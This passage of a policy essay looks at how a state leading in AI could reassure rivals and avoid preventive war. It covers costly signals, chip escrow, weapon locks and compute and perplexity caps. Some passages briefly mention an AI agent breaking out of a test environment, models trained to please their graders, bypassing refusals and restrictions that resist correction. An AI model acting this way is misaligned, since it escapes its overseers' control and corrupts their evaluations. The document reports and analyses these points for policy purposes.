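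Egypt may be the more useful warning. Nasser ended up in a war without needing to be aggressive, because he thought that an attack was unlikely and that offering reassurance would lose him support. An American president would be in much the same position if they doubted that China would ever attack a data centre and had told voters that America must win the AI race.

### Three ways out

In the model, the leading state can prevent an attack in three ways that don't require its rival to trust a bare promise. It can make the shift in power smaller, give the rival something that will outlast the shift, or remove its own ability to exploit the shift.

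**Making the shift smaller.** In the second example, the rival stops needing more than the whole prize once its later chance of winning is at least 0.2 instead of 0.05. The leading state therefore has to give up only part of its lead. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that, in a model where both sides are fully informed, shifts never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. It gives demilitarised zones and abandoned arms programmes as examples. The equivalent for AI would be caps on computing power or capabilities. Slowing the shift would also help, because it gives diplomats more rounds in which to bargain. The assumption of full information is a serious limitation here, because a state can't negotiate over a source of power it can't see.

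One way to reassure a rival is to give it something now that it will keep after power shifts. The rival in the second example falls 0.15 short because it can't count on its share of tomorrow's prize. An asset received today would close that gap if it were worth about 16% of tomorrow's prize and nobody could take it back, even by war. Fearon finds a version of this in the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too.

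An annual payment from the leading state's AI profits wouldn't reassure the rival, because the leading state could stop paying. Chips on the rival's own soil might, until they became obsolete. But some assets make the recipient stronger, which worries the giver. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns couldn't trust him not to use the improved position to demand more. The two countries went to war. A leading state that handed its best models to a weaker rival could face the same problem, even though it would be the stronger side.

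**Removing the ability to exploit the shift.** There would be no reason for war today if the leading state bargained tomorrow as though the rival's chance of winning were still 0.7. Slantchev considers this promise and explains why it isn't believable when only the leading state's own restraint supports it. Something else would have to hold the state to it, such as a technical lock, a group of other countries with a real veto, or an AI system that refuses certain orders. The leading state is most likely to prefer this option, because it is the only one of these that would let it keep its whole lead. The arrangement would also have to survive the leading state's superintelligence, which its government could order to find a way around it.

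## Promising not to use an advantage

A leading state that refuses to give up its lead can still promise not to use it against anyone. Aarne and Petrie call this a sovereignty guarantee, an assurance that a state that gets ahead will not threaten the others' independence or nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee is stricter, because it requires that AI not put any state far ahead.

Leaders prefer to promise respect for sovereignty because they can then keep the new medicines, the economic growth and nearly everything else that a lead in AI would bring. Laggards prefer a balance of power, mainly because they would have less leverage to renegotiate later. Suppose Beijing lets the United States race ahead in exchange for a promise not to build anything that would neutralise China's missiles. The two governments can list the dangers they foresee today, such as a much better missile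 defence. Ten years later, American AI systems might invent a way to neutralise the missiles that neither government had foreseen, and China would have to reopen the negotiations when it was far behind economically and technologically. Its warheads would still give it some leverage, but less than it has now, so it has good reason to hold out for a balance of power today.

The leading state could guarantee other states' sovereignty by promising not to develop technology that undermines nuclear deterrents. Governments have restricted missile defences by treaty before, but inspectors would have to monitor the country's entire research system to rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet. The leading state could instead promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten others, which would also protect countries without nuclear weapons.

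### Why good behaviour today proves little

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable and describe two obstacles, one of which they call the power-shift problem. A state's conduct today shows only how it behaves while others can still punish it, and a penalty that seems severe now may seem trivial to a state with superintelligence. A deposit worth 3% of a country's annual output would be worth only 0.3% of that output if AI made the economy ten times larger.

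Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* why promises are harder to believe than threats. A state's threat to fight over an island becomes more believable as the state grows stronger, because it will be more willing to fight, but its promise to leave the island alone becomes less believable, because even a hostile state would leave it alone until it was strong enough to take it. Yoder adds that honest states are often reluctant to send reassuring signals, since the available ones tend to leave them more exposed to attack. This reluctance makes them harder to distinguish from hostile states.

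The other obstacle is the type-shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is its hidden motives, which here means how much it would want to exploit a decisive strategic advantage. Most models assume that these motives never change, but governments lose elections, and leaders who had no interest in dominating anyone may develop one when it becomes easy. In the simplest version that Patell and Guest give, a rival that is sure of the leading state's present good intentions still refrains from attacking only if

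p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that the leading state turns aggressive later, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is what domination would cost it. If domination would be twenty times as bad as the war, a 6% chance of a change of heart is enough to justify attacking.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, suggests that AI might greatly improve lie detection, so that leaders could prove they intend to keep the agreements they sign. That would be useful, but it couldn't test the intentions of future leaders. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because each round of talks gives the rival new evidence about whoever is in charge at the time.

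### Four ways to pay for a promise

A state that planned to dominate everyone would also declare peaceful intent, because a bare statement requires little sacrifice. A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not find it worthwhile. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts the costs by when the state incurs them and whether its later conduct affects them.

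| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's independence |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | The government builds expensive facilities for testing AI |
| Installment cost | Later | None | It commits to years of accounting for how its data centres use their chips |
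| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers what it paid | It places valuable AI chips under another country's control |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the testing facilities and the chip accounting among its examples of costly signals in AI policy. Both would have practical uses, but neither would impose any extra penalty on the leading state if it later attacked.

Breaking a public vow carries a penalty, but a weak one. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. Foreign governments normally punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state might not need them. Patell and Guest think breaking the vow would still do some harm to a dominant state's reputation, which it might care about because it might rather be admired for its prosperity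 than rule as a tyrant. They don't expect this concern for reputation to be enough by itself.

In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more believable even when they were small, while the other three kinds worked only when they were large. Quek's main examples are signals of resolve, such as building a nuclear base abroad to show willingness to defend an ally, so the result may not apply to a promise of restraint by a state that is about to become far stronger.

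### Why an aggressive state would copy a sunk cost

Suppose a rival can't tell whether the leading state is restrained, and would gain nothing from dominating others, or aggressive, and would value domination at 100. A preventive war would leave the leading state worse off by 20. The rival will hold off only if the leading state first gives up something worth 15 that it can't get back. The numbers are invented, but the structure is that of Patell and Guest's formal model.

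1. A restrained state compares losing 15 with losing 20 in a war, so it pays.
2. An aggressive state also pays 15 and avoids the war. It then builds superintelligence and takes its 100, which leaves it 85 ahead.
3. The rival sees the same payment in both cases and learns nothing. If it thought there was an even chance that the leading state was aggressive, it still thinks so.
4. The rival could demand more, but above 20 the restrained state would rather fight, while the aggressive state would go on paying up to 120.

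Making a promise of restraint more burdensome deters the honest state rather than the dishonest one, because the dishonest state has more to gain from being believed. The reverse is true when a state mobilises troops to show that it will fight. A state that is bluffing has less to gain from being believed, so the burden can help distinguish it from one that means to fight.

Patell and Guest claim in their main text that an aggressive state always has an incentive to copy a sunk cost. Their appendix shows that this is slightly too strong, since an aggressive state would refuse a sunk cost greater than the cost of war plus the value of domination. But a restrained state would refuse any sunk cost greater than the cost of war alone, so an aggressive state would still copy any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept. Sunk costs therefore cannot distinguish the two, and installment costs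 fail for the same reason.

A penalty for breaking the promise can give even an aggressive state a reason to keep it. If domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 110, the state does better by keeping its word. The rival still can't tell which kind of state it faces, but it no longer needs to know. In the model, this works whenever the penalty is at least as large as the value of domination. Refusing the penalty could also reveal that a state is aggressive. An aggressive state might be so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than hold an advantage it can't use. It would then reject a large enough penalty, while a restrained state would accept it.

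The model has only two kinds of state, and some real states might reveal their intentions. Yoder reports that in models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently pursue their aims at once rather than hide them. A state that tries to reassure others is therefore probably not among the greediest. This is weaker evidence when superintelligence is at stake, because a greedy state has so much to gain by waiting.

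### Laws and doctrines

The president could order the armed forces not to carry out first strikes, meaning nuclear or non-nuclear attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The president could put this policy in a national security memorandum or the military's standing rules of engagement. A first strike would then break a published rule, and some officers might object. But the same president, or the next one, could withdraw the rule, perhaps secretly.

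Mazarr proposes a formal commitment by the United States and China not to preempt each other's AI progress. He doesn't think promises alone could overcome the two countries' distrust, but he expects them to provide a baseline for further measures. He also suggests restraint in using new AI capabilities as they arrive. This would work best if progress is as gradual as he expects, because each small advantage that the leading state left unused would add to its record of restraint. But that record would only cover a period when others could still punish the state.

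Congress could make it harder for a president to attack alone. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without approval has to report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers have found ways around it, arguing that air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities" and that strikes on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense.

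AI could make such arguments easier. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat that involves members of the armed forces and that either lasts more than a week or is expected by the president to last that long. An attack by autonomous weapons lasting an afternoon might meet neither condition. The rules on covert action have loopholes too. In extraordinary circumstances the president can inform only eight members of Congress, or give no advance notice and explain "in a timely fashion". Congress and the White House have disputed what that phrase means.

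Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a deadline and requiring consultation before any use of force against a foreign state. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a proposal from the legal research institute LawAI, would require congressional consent for major government uses of AI. If that requirement covered military systems, legislators could object before a powerful system went into service, when they would have more time to do so than just before an attack.

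These laws make an attack politically riskier and increase the number of people who could warn others about it. But a dominant government could ignore the laws, classify the operation, or win the vote. Giving the decision to Congress may also do little to reassure Beijing, since Congress might want to use the advantage. And Beijing could take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that the United States is close to having some, which might frighten it.

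### Rules built into the AI

Developers write model specifications, documents that describe how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow them. They could add a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A system that followed the specification would refuse to help plan the overthrow of a foreign government. The government could publish the specification, announce proposed changes, and require an audit whenever someone removed the sovereignty requirement.

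At present, a determined operator could easily get around such a restriction. Users can often coax models into doing things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing. The rival would therefore have to check that every known system still carried the restriction and that the leading state had no secret system without it. If it couldn't, the specification would still be a public statement of intent and would take some effort to remove, but it would not prevent an attack.

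Washington is also unlikely to accept such a restriction. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that an appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A rule that makes a model refuse military orders would give the Pentagon a similar reason to object. A foreign official following the case would also have seen the government reject limits on its use of AI.

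### Chips held in another country

A penalty is more believable if someone else already holds what the leading state would lose. In an escrow arrangement, the state would hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise.

The arrangement has to specify when the leading state gets its assets back. If it recovers them on a fixed date, it can wait and attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest an asset that the leading state can leave in escrow indefinitely and still use, such as AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies could keep training and running models on the chips remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone. Another option is to return the assets a set number of years after AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

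Losing the deposit would have to hurt the leading state at least as much as dominating others would benefit it, and nobody knows how to measure that benefit. A government is unlikely to hand over half its chips, and if it hands over a tenth, it might replace them quickly once superintelligence is designing the factories. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. The prospect of losing the original Declaration of Independence probably wouldn't stop a president from trying to conquer the world, but the general idea of choosing assets that stay scarce is sensible.

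A dominant state could also take its assets back by force. The host could reduce that danger by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack on anyone, so the dominant state would have to defeat its rival and seize the chips at once. That is harder than defeating the rival alone, but a state that could disarm a nuclear power could probably do it.

### Weapons that fire only in defence

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their offensive use. Such a weapon would stay locked unless it confirmed that an enemy had attacked. If most of a country's arsenal worked this way, its government would find it very hard to launch a surprise attack. Patell and Guest call this kind of measure a foreclosure guarantee, which makes a feared action very difficult or impossible regardless of what the state later wants. Such a guarantee would solve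 the type-shift problem, because a new and more aggressive president would inherit the same locked weapons.

The leading state could undo the guarantee by removing the locks, building other weapons without them, or feeding the weapons false evidence of an attack. Its rival would try to hide a real attack from the weapons. Both sides would also have a reason to argue for firing conditions that they secretly knew how to fake. A simpler lock would be harder to fool. For example, a lock that shuts a missile down when it enters a particular country's airspace only requires detecting the missile's location, rather than determining who started the war.

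Aarne and Petrie imagine drones whose AI distinguishes attack from defence and refuses to attack. But armies often describe strikes on an enemy's launch sites as defensive, and engineers don't yet know how to stop a government from replacing the drone's chip with an unrestricted one once a war begins.

Purely defensive weapons can also threaten a rival. A missile shield that fires only at incoming warheads would pass any test of defensive use, but if it worked well enough, its owner could attack with other weapons without fearing nuclear retaliation. A sovereignty guarantee therefore has to limit some defences as well as some attacks.

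Penalties could also be automatic. For example, power to the leading state's military data centres might shut off as soon as sensors detected that the state had carried out a first strike. No politician could then overlook the offence, but a false alarm could disarm the country for nothing, and a rival might fake one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that such commitments are dangerous because people can't easily stop them. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They also cite an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it.

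### Binding the next system and its inventions

A restriction on today's AI gives little protection if the AI can design a successor without it. Each AI would have to refuse to help build a new model unless that model carried the same restriction, and this would have to work every time. If each new generation had a 95% chance of keeping the restriction, the chance of it surviving ten generations would be about 60%.

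Inventions are even harder to restrict. An AI might refuse every request to design a weapon but help physicists build better sensors, which the navy could then use to find enemy submarines. The AI's restrictions wouldn't apply to the sensors, so anyone could use them without its permission. A guarantee that covered all such inventions would have to keep AI out of much ordinary science, including the research that made the leading state want superintelligence. Laggards are suspicious of sovereignty guarantees for a similar reason, because those guarantees can't list technologies that nobody has invented.

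Making the restriction permanent would be dangerous because developers need to be able to change a system's goals if they discover that those goals are wrong. An AI designed to resist changes to its respect for sovereignty, and to pass that resistance on to its successors, might also resist an urgent correction. A permanent restriction would therefore reassure a rival that fears dominance, but it should alarm one that fears loss of control.

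The same method could lock in obedience to a particular ruler instead of respect for other countries, and a mistake in the wording might be as permanent as the principle. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can make threats believable as well as promises. A state that could prove its AI would never attack first could use similar methods to prove that it would carry out a threat unless others paid.

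### How much reassurance a rival needs

Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reason for distrusting such promises is that a state with vastly better AI could invent and deploy one breakthrough after another faster than anyone could respond. A promise about particular weapons, such as missiles or cyberweapons, would soon be out of date. Delaney also doubts promises made before a state gains a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody could hold the state to them afterward.

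Patell and Guest largely accept this for a rival that is sure the leading state will get such an advantage and would want to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts, because partial reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

Suppose a rival would attack if it put the chance of being dominated above 10%. It thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the leading state will get it, and a 50% chance that the leading state would use it. Multiplying these gives 15%, so it attacks. If a set of assurances reduced the last figure to 30%, the result would be 9%, and the rival would wait. But if the rival were certain of the first two, the same assurances would leave a 30% chance of domination. (These numbers are invented too.)

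Informed people disagree widely about whether a country that alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks this is more likely than not. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that the chance was below 10%, because the country's weapons would have to defeat a nuclear deterrent very reliably. A government that agreed with the reader might need little or no reassurance.

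The reply to Hendrycks and Khoja is convincing for now, while a rival can reasonably doubt all three things, but it gets weaker if AI progress removes those doubts. A leading state that had just shown it could track every enemy submarine would have to reassure a rival that no longer doubted that dominance was possible. The leading state would also be better able by then to recover its chips and evade its own locks. Combining several measures helps if they fail for different reasons, but a large enough advantage could defeat most of them at once.

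This gives the leading state a reason to begin early, while a modest assurance may still be enough and its rivals can still punish it for cheating. The leading state also has a reason to be careful about what it says at home, because telling voters that its AI will make the country unbeatable removes the doubts that make its promises to foreigners believable.

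## Caps on compute and capabilities

A cap keeps a leading state's advantage in AI from becoming enormous, so its rival can rely less on promises that future governments will show restraint. If Washington stays below an agreed level of AI, Beijing has less need to guess whether a later president would order a disarming strike, because the United States shouldn't have the means to carry one out.

A cap could make peace possible while leaving the leading state well ahead. In the two-day bargaining model, the rival attacked when its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.05, but peace was possible when it was about to fall only to 0.2. A cap that limited the fall to 0.2 would be enough.

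The rival still has to trust that the leading state is obeying the cap and won't abandon it. But inspectors can check today whether a data centre exceeds a limit, which they can't do for a government's behaviour in 2035. If the rival catches a breach early, it also still has most of its strength to respond.

### What a cap can limit

Training an AI model takes a vast number of multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a thousand of them can do about 10²⁴ in 12 days.

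A treaty could cap the number of computing operations in a single training run. This would limit how capable any one model can get with known methods. A country could still own as many chips as it likes, train many models and run millions of copies of them. Inspectors would need access to data centres to establish what the chips are doing.

A cap on a country's total computing power also limits how many copies of an AI system it can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. Inspectors only have to find and count chips, which exposes fewer secrets. But the country could use its whole allowance on one training run, and the cap also restricts ordinary commercial AI.

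A cap on measured capabilities comes closest to limiting what the rival fears. A treaty might ban any model that can carry out AI research by itself, but not restrict chips or training methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that they would prefer such a limit. They chose to cap compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a test would reveal a forbidden ability only after the model existed.

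The tests are also getting less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A developer also may not want outsiders to publish their findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. A government would presumably be at least as reluctant to share such evidence with a foreign power.

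### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft sets these limits on training:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

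The ceiling is very low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law defines frontier models as those above 10²⁶. MIRI defends its figure by arguing that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so a ceiling set too high could be disastrous. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) kept the same numbers.

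The draft would also require every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be housed in declared data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

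New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would follow them from fabrication to installation, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing a representative of each major bloc inside the factories. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes hardware that reports its computation directly to an international agency as well as to the company responsible for it.

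Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, especially if a government helps to hide them. Investigators would go through sales records and electricity use, interview people who build data centres, and rely on spies and whistleblowers. The table shows how long each cluster would need to reach the draft's ceiling, assuming its chips work together efficiently, alongside Scher and colleagues' judgements about the search.

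| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might therefore stay hidden and exceed the ceiling in under two weeks. This is a reason to set the ceiling well below the compute a dangerous system would need. If such a system needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the same cluster would have to run for more than three years to build it, and investigators would have that long to find the cluster.

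### How a fixed cap erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, which the research group Epoch AI describes as rising "software efficiency". Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. If that continues, a developer obeying a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after three years, build a system that would take about 27 times as much computation today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

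The true rate may be higher, since MIRI reports that newer data point to a much faster trend. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, then after three years the same cap would allow as much as a cap 216 times larger does today. If it fell tenfold each year, the multiple would be 1,000. Falling prices are the wrong measure of this rate, because AI also gets cheaper when chips do or when companies accept thinner profits, and neither lets a developer do more with a fixed number of operations.

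Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty with limits based on the average rate of progress would not protect against the next jump.

The negotiators could lower the cap on a schedule to hold ability constant. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. But the smallest cluster that inspectors need to monitor would shrink at the same rate, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and half of one after three, which is approaching the power of a good home computer.

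Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty would have to restrict research too. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a better algorithm can fit on a memory stick, and as AI does more of the research there are fewer people to interview. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the research AI performs and how a company divides its computing power between uses. Inspectors could at least use those figures to see when interviews were becoming useless.

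For a rival that fears dominance, it matters whether both countries learn of the efficiency improvements that erode a cap on computation. If both do, the cap weakens for both and their relative positions stay about the same. But if the leading state keeps its methods secret and they are three times as efficient, an equal cap gives it the equivalent of three times as much computation as its rival.

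### Breakout

Breakout means leaving a limit, openly or in secret, and reaching the forbidden capability before others can respond. A rival that accepts a cap needs to know how long it would have. A rough estimate is

warning time = F / (n × 10¹⁵) − d

where F is the computation needed for the forbidden system, n is the number of H100-equivalents the cheat can use, the first term is in seconds, and d is how long the others take to notice.

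Suppose the forbidden system needs 10²⁷ FLOP of training (an invented figure) and the leading state has 100,000 chips in one place. Training would take about 116 days. If inspectors noticed after 30 days, the rival would have 86 days to protest, threaten or sabotage. With a million chips, training would take only 12 days, so the rival would learn of it after it had finished. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, then after three years even the 100,000 chips would finish in about four days.

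This is a strong argument for capping a country's total computing power as well as the size of its training runs. If a treaty caps only the runs, the chips a country would need to break it are already installed and switched on. Scher and colleagues consider destroying existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decide against it to keep the benefits of today's AI, and rely on inspectors and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning of a violation.

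Capping capabilities alone may give very little warning. In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues that a permitted use, such as AI that writes software unaided, could be a very short step from a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. He would rather set the limit earlier, at chip factories or concentrations of computing power, which a foreign government can observe.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes another way that warning time can disappear. If a treaty limits finished models but not research, companies will keep discovering better methods, and these will accumulate unused. Whoever breaks the limit or steals the methods can then very quickly reach the level AI would have reached without the treaty. If methods improve threefold each year, a breakout that would once have taken nine months might take one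 month after two years.

### Equal and unequal limits

Negotiators also have to decide whether both countries get the same limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading state has 100 units of computing power and the rival has 20, and that chip factories could supply each with ten times as much within a few years.

| Agreement | Leading state later | Rival later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 |
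| Freeze at current levels | 100 | 20 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed ratio of five to one | 1,000 | 200 |

A freeze stops the leading state from pulling further ahead, but makes the rival's inferiority permanent. An equal ceiling does the most to relieve a fear of dominance, but requires the biggest concession from the leading state, which has to stand still while its rival catches up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would close the gap in capabilities in only about six months.

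A fixed ratio between two states' compute reassures the rival only if it comes with a ceiling. Without one, if superintelligence takes 500 units of compute, a leading state held to a 5:1 ratio still reaches it while the rival has 100.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of five to five to three. It named the ships each navy had to scrap, and the signatories told each other when they replaced a ship. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure but accepted 60%, partly because the Americans and British agreed not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which limited how much of their larger fleets could reach Japan. The United States also had two oceans to defend.

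An AI treaty could work the same way. Beijing might tolerate a ratio of three to one if Washington also accepted limits, such as a cap on how much computing power its armed forces could use. But many Japanese officers resented their navy's ratio as a mark of inferiority, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the naval treaty.

The naval treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a navy could build, so the navies competed in building cruisers close to the limit. A cap on the size of each training run would similarly leave the number of runs unlimited.

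Japan's departure posed no immediate threat because a new battleship took about four years to build. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 also gave the parties more time than its exit clause suggests. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later one, so that neither could hope to block the other's retaliation after striking first. A party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing threats from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the United States installed the first new interceptors in Alaska in 2004.

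Russia responded mildly at first. It dropped START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force, and it still had thousands of warheads that the small American system couldn't stop. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

The timing of the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would worry a rival considering an AI cap. The treaty began between rough equals and lasted thirty years, but the United States left after Russia had become much weaker. This fits the prediction that states abandon agreements when the balance of power shifts in their favor. The stated reason for leaving also had little to do with Russia, and a cap between Washington and Beijing could likewise fail if a third country started its own AI project. MIRI's team answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories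 that make them and access to cloud computing could keep outsiders from getting far. That is plausible while the supply chain is so concentrated.

When the United States gave six months' notice in 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the notice was reassuring because missile defences take years to build. A state with its chips already running could use six months to finish training a model above the cap. An AI treaty would therefore need to keep inspectors in place throughout the notice period, and preferably keep some of the chips switched off.

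### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a cap based on what models have learned instead of how much computation went into them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then

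log-perplexity = the average of −ln p over the whole text

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance every time would score 0.69. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the essay's main figures. The last column adds the equivalent probability to these, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical chance given to the right token |
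|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and would then set the next one. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

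Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. They wrote that limits on how far AI exceeds people could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also said that an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment, and that OpenAI had responded in September by pausing work on its strongest models. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

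Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity cap doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, at least for the first stage of training. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach 0.70 with a tenth of the computation, the limit is still 0.70. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same algorithm would let the developer train a more capable model.

There may be little time to agree on a cap. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's published scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, about as long as Washington and Beijing needed to agree on an incident channel. The trend is based on 13 models and a small test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, so part of the acceleration could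 be an artefact.

### Objections from Kaplan and others

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

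Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity cap set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved up to late 2025.

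According to Lorica, Anthropic's reply raises two problems with limiting pretraining. Developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which can teach models to please their graders. They could also spend the time looking for better training methods, which would add to the stockpile of unused progress that worries Larsen and colleagues.

Developers could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot this at once, but a company could worsen its model's score in subtler ways, or switch to a training method for which the score is a poor measure of capability.

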